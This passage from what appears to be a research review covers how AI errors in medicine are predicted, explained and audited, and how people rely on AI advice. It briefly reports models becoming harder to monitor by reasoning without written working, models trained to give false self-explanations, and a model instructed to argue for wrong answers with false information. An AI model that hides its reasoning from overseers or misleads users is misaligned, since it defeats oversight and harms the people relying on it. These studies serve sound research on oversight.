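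| Qwen3-32B, shown five similar past cases | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the target model's answers | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' answers | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.029 |

Training the predictor on eight models raised its AUROC by 0.04 on average, compared with training on the target model alone. The generalized predictor also worked for models that were missing from the training data. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a predictor trained specifically on that model. This matters to a hospital that has just installed a model and has no record of its mistakes.

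The method in the third row may be the most practical for a hospital that can't train a model. For each new answer, a program looks up the five most similar past cases and shows them, with their outcomes, to a second language model that judges the answer. This helped the larger Qwen model but not the smaller one.

Xiao and colleagues tested what the predictors learn by removing information step by step. Predictions got worse without the answer's phrasing, and worse again with only the question. Including the option the model had chosen raised the generalized predictor's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the single-model predictor's by 4. The predictor therefore works partly by comparing the answer with what it has learned about the subject. Like the networks that reread head scans at Stanford, it will tend to miss errors that it would make itself.

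The predictors adapted less well to new questions than to new models. When Xiao and colleagues used the predictor trained on MMLU for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (both had an AUROC of 0.90), but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the one trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it with 5% of the new dataset, about 700 labelled answers, reduced the error to 0.031. A hospital could perhaps collect that many, but specialists would have to grade them. TriviaQA's questions are also much more similar to MMLU's exam questions than either set is to a doctor's notes about a particular patient.

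### Self-descriptions that fit any model

A doctor might ask a model a broader question, such as which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether such self-descriptions are specific to the model that gives them. The researchers measured how twelve models, counting some twice, with and without reasoning, behaved in nine evaluations of things such as accuracy, lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions, and calculated the correlation r between predictions and behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

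The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. The models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" had a higher correlation, 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had the highest, 0.35. The models' predictions about themselves seem to mostly reflect a rough idea of how AI systems behave.

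In the evaluation closest to error prediction, models estimated their own accuracy in different subjects. For models that saw the questions, the correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was 0.43. The other models' actual accuracy in each subject was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. A hospital may therefore learn more about a model's weak subjects from published results for similar models than from the model's own estimates.

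This result doesn't settle whether the models have self-knowledge about accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in this evaluation was specific to a single model, because the same subjects were hard for all the models, so it left little self-knowledge to test. Their stronger evidence comes from evaluations where models differed widely, such as whether an AI agent follows a company's policies. Self-prediction was weak there too, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22.

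The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was to lower predicted rates of harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points compared with asking the same question about AI agents in general. If a similar bias affects questions about mistakes, a doctor might get a more accurate answer by asking what a typical model would get wrong.

### Evidence that models have some privileged access

The same overlap between models complicates the comparison of Qwen and Llama. If two models mostly fail on the same questions, predicting one model's errors is nearly the same as predicting the other's, and any private information does not show up. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in the questions where models differ.

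Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a model's errors from internal activations recorded as a model reads a question. Some classifiers used the activations of the model they were predicting, and others used those of a different model. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But they did give one on the factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, which were about a fifth of all factual questions. For the three main models, this advantage in AUROC was between 0.015 and 0.034 when averaged over the network's layers, and between 0.03 and 0.08 at the best layer. There was no such advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that whether a model can retrieve a particular fact is specific to that model, while anyone who reads a mathematical problem can see how difficult it is.

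This is direct evidence of privileged information about errors, though the effect is modest. Reading that information requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital with a closed model can't use it unless the model's replies also contain it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found signs that some private information does reach the text. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on cases such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model then guessed how the first would answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

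gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the accuracy of the guesses from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The gain fell in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is the best evidence so far that a model's explanation of its own answer contains information that an outsider's explanation lacks. The practical difference is small, since if the guesses start at 70% accuracy, 3 points of gain add only about one correct guess in 100.

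The advantage might also come from similarity rather than self-access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over an earlier finding that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage beyond this similarity. Since Mayne and colleagues took the replacement explanations from other model families, the same objection may apply to their result. If the objection is right, a close relative of the primary model could explain the primary model's answers about as well as the primary model itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

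Even a clear result here would concern the model's behaviour, not its errors. Like a faithful surrogate, an explanation can help a doctor predict the model's next answer even if that answer and the one being explained are both wrong. Explanations can also fail at the easier task of predicting the model's answers. Between 5% and 15% of them led all five models guessing those answers to the wrong prediction.

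The size of these effects matters more to a hospital than the dispute over their cause. In the tests on factual questions, privileged access required seeing the model's internals and gave no consistent advantage across the full set of questions. Learning from several models' past mistakes, rather than the target model's alone, raised the AUROC by about 0.04 and required only a record of answers and outcomes.

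### Long answers and written reasoning

Most of these tests check whether a whole answer is right, but a doctor who receives a page-long summary with one wrong dose needs to know which line to distrust. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, built tasks in which a computer can check every part of a long answer, such as multiplying two matrices. They tested more than 50 models, mainly using token probabilities to measure confidence. The probabilities often failed to separate right from wrong entries within an answer, but were more informative about whole lines. The tasks are artificial, and locating the error in a clinical summary is probably harder still, because medical text is harder to divide into parts that are simply right or wrong.

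Amit and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering made models more accurate but made their confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's medical results only partly fit this pattern. With reasoning, the AUROC of GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.80 on exam questions and from 0.79 to 0.73 on research abstracts, but rose from 0.73 to 0.77 on difficult diagnoses. A hospital that turns on reasoning should therefore retest its error predictor.

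Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way for doctors to find mistakes, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out any working. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with competition problems that take strong students about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

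## Tests of readable accounts: describing where and why a model fails

A description of where a model fails, or of what led it to a particular output, could show a doctor what to check, which a probability of error alone can't do. But a readable description can still be wrong or useless, so researchers test descriptions too, ideally on models whose flaws they already know.

### Rules for when a model is wrong

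Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, developed a way to learn readable rules that separate a model's wrong outputs from its right ones. They tried it on ViLBERT, which answers questions about pictures, and RoBERTa, which answers multiple-choice questions that need common sense. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and record which ones it gets wrong.
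2. Describe each question by simple features, such as its words, broader categories for those words, and the objects in the picture.
3. Search for combinations of features that pick out questions where at least 60% of the model's answers are wrong.
4. Set aside the questions that these rules cover and search the rest again, up to 50 times.
5. Test the rules on questions kept out of the search, and discard any that are right less than 60% of the time.

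Four of the rules show what the method produces.

| Model | Condition | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | A "what" question that mentions a letter | 82.7% |
| ViLBERT | A "what time" question about a picture with a clock | 90.7% |
| ViLBERT | A "where is the" question about a fruit | 80% |
| RoBERTa | The correct answer is an American state | 70% |

A user can act on the rule about clocks, because anyone who knows it can read the clock themselves. The rule about fruit is less trustworthy. For one picture, ViLBERT answered the question "Where is the apple?" with "table", and the scoring program marked this wrong because the expected answer was "on desk". The fruit rule therefore partly describes a fault in the scoring, and a hospital with unreliable labels could likewise learn rules that partly describe faults in its own records.

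Only someone who already knows the correct answer can apply the rule about American states, and the same is true of Geneva's figure for chronic subdural haematomas. To get rules that staff can use, a hospital would have to restrict the search to facts available beforehand, such as the reason for the scan.

The rules also leave many errors unexplained. Gao and colleagues' 81 rules for RoBERTa covered 60.8% of its errors, but their 404 rules for ViLBERT covered only 14.1%. The researchers deliberately chose a precise description of some errors over a vague description of most. When they used 40 of the rules to send questions about text in pictures to a specialised model, accuracy rose only from 69.47% to 69.64%, partly because the rules selected fewer than 4% of the questions.

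Later methods look for groups of similar images on which a model fails. *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes one called Domino, which uses a model trained on images and text to retrieve a phrase describing each group it finds. Some other methods leave people to work out what the images in a group have in common. All these methods depend on the stored cases, and *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that statistical analysis may miss kinds of failure that are rare in the data.

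### How LIME explains a single output

Surrogate explanations describe what a model responds to, not when it is wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used method for producing them, called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It explains one output at a time:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as symptoms, words or patches of an image.
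2. Make thousands of altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output f.
4. Give each copy a weight w = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear model g that uses only a few of the parts, choosing its coefficients to make the sum of w(f − g)² as small as possible.
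6. Show the coefficients to the user.

Suppose a black box gives a patient an 80% chance of having flu. The figure falls to 50% without the sneezing and to 60% without the headache, but rises to 90% without the entry "no fatigue". If these effects are additive, LIME's coefficients are +30, +20 and −10 percentage points. The doctor sees that sneezing and headache led to the prediction and that the lack of fatigue counted against it. The coefficients would be the same if the patient had hay fever rather than flu, because LIME never uses the correct diagnosis.

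Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an output that is reasonable but wrong. Google's Inception network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric guitar, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They say this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier despite the wrong label, because the mistake is understandable. That trust may be justified for the classifier as a whole, but a person who has to act on this label would be misled.

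Another example from the same paper is the best argument for such explanations. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts that contained "Posting" were about atheism. On websites about the same two subjects, which had no such headers, the classifier was only 57% accurate. An error predictor trained on the posts would probably not have predicted these errors, because the header words led to correct answers on the posts. A reader who knows that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism could suspect the problem without any labelled websites.

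Ribeiro and colleagues also planted a flaw in the wolf classifier, making it rely on snow by training it on 20 pictures chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

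*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's explanations are also uncertain, because LIME relies on random sampling. And if the black box responds in a complicated way even to small changes in its input, no linear model will describe it well.

### What fidelity measures and what it omits

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how well an explanation describes a model by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turn each explanation into a set of curves, one for each input, that show how the prediction changes with that input's value. For a new case, they read one number off each curve and add the numbers up. The fidelity of the result is:

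R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

Here f is the black box's prediction for a case, g is the rebuilt prediction, and f̄ is the average of the black box's predictions. A score of 1 means the rebuilt predictions match the black box's exactly, and 0 means they are no better than predicting f̄ for every case.

Selbæk and Hammer compared four methods on 13 datasets. SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs, scored 0.80. Accumulated local effects and partial dependence, which both plot the average effect of each input, scored 0.71 and 0.70. LIME scored 0.54, but this rose to 0.76 when the researchers used a regression to rescale its curves, so the curves had mostly shown the direction of the effects correctly but not their size. All four methods scored below zero when the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, which confirms that the measure depends on an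 explanation's content.

Fidelity does not take into account the correct answers or whether a person can follow the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that a method could score well but be useless in practice if it spread its explanation over forty inputs.

Explanations made of separate curves also can't show interactions. Suppose a model predicts a higher risk only for patients who take exactly one of two drugs, and half of all patients take each drug, independently of the other. The average prediction is the same with and without each drug, so both curves are flat and the fidelity is zero, although the two drugs fully determine the prediction.

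Complexity and sparseness, two other popular measures, have worse problems. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs. When Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling the curves, the damaged version scored better on each measure about two-thirds of the time.

The study is also relevant to Rudin's objection to black boxes because a simple additive model fitted directly to the outcomes had an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for the black boxes and 0.895 for predictions rebuilt from SHAP.

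### A blinded audit of models with planted flaws

An explanation can have high average fidelity and still miss a serious fault that affects a small group of patients. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this by planting faults in models and asking GPT-6 Astra to audit them.

Researchers used records from the International Stroke Trial, a large study of stroke patients in the 1990s, to train four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They made three flawed copies of each of these eight clean models, 24 in all. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times without being told which were flawed. It could write code to send invented patients to a model and get back predictions, but it had no access to the model's internals. In six more audits, of two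 clean neural networks, it had access to the weights, which brought the total to 102.

| Planted flaw | What the flaw did | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Lowered the risk for patients with a certain combination of characteristics | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed risk factor | Made an established danger sign lower the risk | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Made the risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay | 24 of 24 |

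The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on the same flawed model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects, so the result amounts to 23 flaws out of 24. The flaws were also large, and most steps and group effects of this size are hard to overlook. Liu and Yang measured the flaws in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a risk p, so a change of −1 lowers a 50% risk to 27%.

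The audits also produced many doubtful findings. A program checked 1,089 of the reported problems against the audited models and rejected 60% of them. Most of the rejected reports described something real but small. Nearly all of these described steps in models built from decision trees, whose predictions naturally change in steps. A typical step would move a 50% risk to about 54%. Other rejected reports were true for only a minority of patients. But 164 reports, 15% of those checked, described problems that the program couldn't find in the model at all.

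GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and it listed more problems on average for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). A hospital therefore can't conclude from a long list that a model is faulty. The order of the list is more informative. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models, while the first problem listed for clean models passed the check in only 6 of 24 runs. Since the check needs only queries and no patient outcomes, Liu and Yang suggest that a program should test each reported problem before a person reads it.

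No human auditor took part, although one comparison used what Liu and Yang call an analyst's surrogate, a regression with 42 terms. They compared it with the language model's surrogates only on fidelity. The language model's surrogates had a slightly higher R² (0.976 compared with 0.959) but typically had 128 terms, too many for a clinician to take in.

Liu and Yang compared the language model's ability to find flaws with that of a script, which found all 24 and made no reports that failed the check. They wrote the script for these three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it use the same measures as the check. The language model had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. The study therefore doesn't show how well either would find an unexpected kind of flaw, or whether a language model is better at this than a statistician.

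An audit by queries also can't detect plausible errors. If a model underestimates every patient's risk by the same amount, its responses look medically sensible, and only outcomes reveal the error. Apparent discoveries also need checking against outcomes. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk more than expected. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs.

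### When access to a model's internals helps

Access to the weights made little difference in the stroke audit. The surrogates for the two clean neural networks had an R² of 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had found a similar result using simulated patients and small networks that contained a planted relationship. When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 27 runs with access to the weights and all 12 with access only to predictions. When it had to read the weights without running code, it became unreliable for a network of 3,457 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

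Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, found a setting where internal access does help. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of ten facts about the case. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation based on entirely different facts, and some were not trained to explain it.

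Another language model, GPT-5.1, then tried to work out each rule from ten randomly chosen cases and the tested model's decisions on them. In some conditions it also received the tested model's explanation or the output of a tool that analyses that model's internals. The table shows how often the resulting rule predicted the tested model's decisions on new cases.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
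|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients (internal) | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (internal) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Automatic search for fitting rules, without GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Gradients and relevance patching, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, were the only internal tools that reliably helped, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. Tools for reading what the model represents internally added little or nothing, apparently because they detected which facts were present rather than which ones mattered for the decision.

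When the models' explanations of themselves were truthful, they were more useful than any internal tool. But a user doesn't know whether an explanation is truthful. Based on the averages in the table, relying on explanations would be more useful than relevance patching only if more than about 70% of the models gave truthful explanations.

The method in the last row doesn't use access to the model's internals. A program searched for decision trees that fit the ten decisions, then combined the trees' votes to predict new cases. With models that gave false explanations, it did about as well as relevance patching. But the search had the advantage of starting from the form of the rule, which someone auditing a commercial product usually doesn't know.

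The number and choice of queries may explain why internal access helped here but not in Liu and Yang's studies. GPT-5.1 had only ten random cases, while GPT-6 Astra could design as many test patients as it wanted. In Pando, the advantage of relevance patching was about 10 percentage points with only three cases and shrank as the number of cases grew. A hospital that can query a product freely may therefore lose little by not seeing its internals, at least if the rule is simple. Zhong and colleagues' models had only two billion parameters, yet no method predicted more than about 61% of their decisions correctly when the rule used four facts.

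### Narratives that read well

Some developers use language models to turn SHAP values into short texts, because few clinicians would want to read a table of coefficients. Other language models, used as graders, rate these texts highly for plausibility and clarity. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the texts also help a reader judge a forecast.

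The primary model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in earlier weeks, the time of year and public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a narrative explaining the forecast. The same two language models, rather than people, then acted as the readers and did five tasks, making 2,730 judgements in total.

In the task closest to error prediction, readers saw a forecast and had to say whether its error was below 5%, between 5% and 15%, between 15% and 30%, or larger. They were right 41.7% of the time with the inputs, the SHAP values and the model's overall accuracy, and 39.2% when they also had the narrative, a difference well within chance. A reader who always chose "between 5% and 15%" would have been right 48% of the time, because the actual error fell in that range in 29 of the 60 weeks. The information summarised in the narratives seems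 to have been of little use for judging the size of the error, and rewriting it as prose couldn't add what was missing.

Lukassen and colleagues repeated the task with narratives written for a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% without a narrative, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The right narratives raised readers' average confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 on a five-point scale, and the wrong ones raised it to 3.90, though the evidence for the second increase was borderline. Narratives also did not significantly improve accuracy when readers predicted how the forecast would respond to changed inputs, or when they judged new forecasts after studying explained examples.

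The most worrying result came from a task in which readers had to label each forecast reliable or unreliable. The researchers had corrupted some of the inputs, for example by entering very low consumption for the weeks before a winter forecast.

| Forecasts labelled unreliable | Without a narrative | With a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

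With the narratives, readers detected corrupted inputs half as often. The writing models had described the distorted SHAP values as if they made sense, instead of pointing out that the consumption figures were strange. Lukassen and colleagues interpret this as false reassurance. But readers also became less suspicious of normal forecasts, by a similar factor (first row), which suggests that the narratives made them more accepting of every forecast rather than worse at telling good inputs from bad ones. In a hospital, either effect would mean that fewer bad outputs get a second look.

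These results are only indirect evidence about people because the readers were language models, which may handle numerical checks differently from an expert. The two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also much weaker than current ones. Lukassen and colleagues think the effect could be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent text. It could also be smaller, since an engineer who knows how much electricity a house uses in January might notice the corrupted figures at once and ignore the narrative.

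## Experiments with members of the public: what changes reliance on AI advice

The readers in the study of electricity forecasts were language models. Researchers usually study how people respond to explanations and warnings by running short experiments with students or paid online participants. One group sees only an AI's answer, while other groups also see a cue, such as an explanation or a probability. Some experiments use the two-step design, in which participants answer before and after seeing the advice, but many compare only the groups' final answers.

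The researchers decide at random who sees the cue and choose questions on which the AI is right a fixed share of the time, so a difference between groups is due to either the cue or chance. But the participants don't represent radiologists well. They often know little about the task, have at most a few dollars at stake, and can't order another test. They may also see far more wrong advice than a working product would give, because researchers need enough errors to study.

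### Early experiments and the record of human-AI teams

Early experiments tested cues such as confidence scores and explanations. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied how these affect people's accuracy and how closely their trust matches the AI's reliability (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*). Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether explanations add anything once people can see the AI's confidence (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). In their experiments, about 100 people per group judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

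On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. With the words behind the AI's answer highlighted, people were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly help on the other two tasks either. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the two likeliest answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

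Teams of a person and an AI do not usually beat both of their members, though the team in the beer task did. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the earlier calculation of when a person should take over flagged cases.

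According to The Living Library, the meta-analysis covered studies published from January 2020 to June 2023, so it includes few experiments with chatbots. A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find new studies and add their results. It estimates the gap at 0.35 standard deviations among experiments that also tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval, from 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps the earlier meta-analysis's, so the gap may not have widened.

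*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which members of the public used language models to interpret ten clinical scenarios. Participants identified relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their usual sources of information.

### Explanations, heatmaps and probabilities

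Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several cues in three experiments with university students. In one, 27 students tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation or heatmap. Their average confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation, although their accuracy did not improve further.

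The other two experiments, one with the visual puzzles and one with LSAT questions, had 20 students in each group. Each student got ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. "Recovery" in the table means rejecting a wrong answer from the AI and finding the right one.

| | Followed right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
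| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Automatic rule (no separate group) | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |
| **LSAT questions** | | | |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

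On the puzzles, the only statistically supported benefit came from seeing the AI's answer at all. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the four groups with AI. Those four groups, which included one with heatmaps, did not differ significantly in accuracy. Their differences in recovery narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), and their differences in following right advice were far from significant (p = 0.21). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a network trained on such puzzles, so even a clear difference between the groups might have been due to the models' different mistakes.

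The automatic rule did better than any group, but nobody actually worked with it. Cohen and colleagues applied it to the answers of students who had seen probabilities, replacing a student's answer with the AI's wherever the AI's top option was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second. The whole gain came from cases where the AI was right. The students had rejected about a quarter of the AI's right answers, and the rule reduced this to 5%. It corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the students had. As in the simulated tests of CoDoC, people might answer differently if they received only the uncertain cases.

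On the LSAT questions, the group with the language model's explanations was significantly more accurate than every other group, and was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper prints identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which may be a copying error. Even this group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

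Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. But the two experiments also used different models and different kinds of explanation, so they can't show which difference mattered. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

### A better score without better judgement

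In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photos and specifications together. Some participants also saw its assessments of the photos alone and the specifications alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both the assessments and the explanations. The researchers measured appropriate reliance as the share of final decisions that were right.

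This share rose from 61.8% among people who saw only the overall advice to 66.9% among those who saw everything. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the score is:

a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice overridden)

The last row of the table applies the same behaviour to a less accurate AI.

| | Overall advice only | With separate assessments and explanations |
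|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Score with the AI right 75% of the time, as in the study | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Score if the AI were right 40% of the time | 53.4% | 52.2% |

People who saw everything followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their score rose because the AI was right three times out of four. If it had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered their score. A person who followed all the advice without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, more than any group. A hospital that tests a new display should therefore look at the first two rows separately.

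Showing people the separate assessments made them follow the AI's advice more often, but mainly when the assessments agreed with each other. In those cases, people followed right advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

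Agreement among the networks in Stanford's haemorrhage monitor is informative, so radiologists would be partly justified in trusting a result more when the networks agree on it. But if they respond to agreement as these car buyers did, they may become less likely to find the bleeds that the tool and all the networks miss.

### Telling people where the AI fails

A warning can also describe the kind of case a model tends to get wrong. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such descriptions with 225 online workers. The workers had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. They worked alone, with an AI, or with an AI and descriptions of its weaknesses.

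The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its errors. Each participant saw 30 cases. The AI was right in 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of 10 cases from two groups that were difficult for it, such as very short reviews or two similar species of woodpecker. In the difficult cases, people in the third condition saw a note giving the AI's accuracy for that type of case, or how often it confused the two classes.

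People who had the AI with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people alone were already right about 90% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the tasks than people who had the AI without descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues say the descriptions improved appropriate reliance in all three domains, which is more than these results support.

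The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who had only the AI's answer did worse on them than people working alone, and adding the descriptions removed that disadvantage. A person who knows that the AI confuses two species can look at the bird and choose between them.

On the reviews, the descriptions had no significant effect in the cases they covered. Cabrera and colleagues think that people didn't know how to use them. But each review was either genuine or fake, so a participant who reversed the AI's answer in all ten difficult cases would have been right in seven. Following the AI in the other 20 would have brought the total to 26 of 30, or 87%. The AI alone was right in 73%, and no group matched that. Telling people that an AI is "20% accurate" on a type of case evidently doesn't lead most of them to reverse its answers.

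The descriptions also seem to have made people rely more on the AI in cases without a note, which was sensible here because the AI was wrong in only one of those 20 cases. In a hospital, where an error predictor leaves more errors unflagged, staff could start treating a missing warning as a sign that the output is right.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop following an adviser that keeps making mistakes. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability on their own, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to give false information.

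In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions with some students, and for the wrong answer in all four with the others. About half of the students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued against the student's answer. For comparison, some students saw only a one-line hint giving the model's answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

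| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust the model that had been wrong. Students who got no feedback were about as likely to follow a model that had been wrong every time as one that had been right every time, and the 10-point difference in the second row could be due to chance. A radiologist who rarely learns which of a program's "no" results were wrong is closer to the students without feedback.

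The top-left figure shows that feedback can also be dangerous. After seeing the model proved right four times, two-thirds of students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the model disagreed. A good record is normally a reason to trust an adviser, but it also makes people more likely to accept the adviser's next mistake.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust mostly starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than growing as the model succeeds. In their first two experiments, most students trusted the model from the beginning, and only feedback about its errors reduced its influence. The results in the table fit this conclusion less well, because feedback that the model had been right was associated with much more reliance on it (67% compared with 38%).

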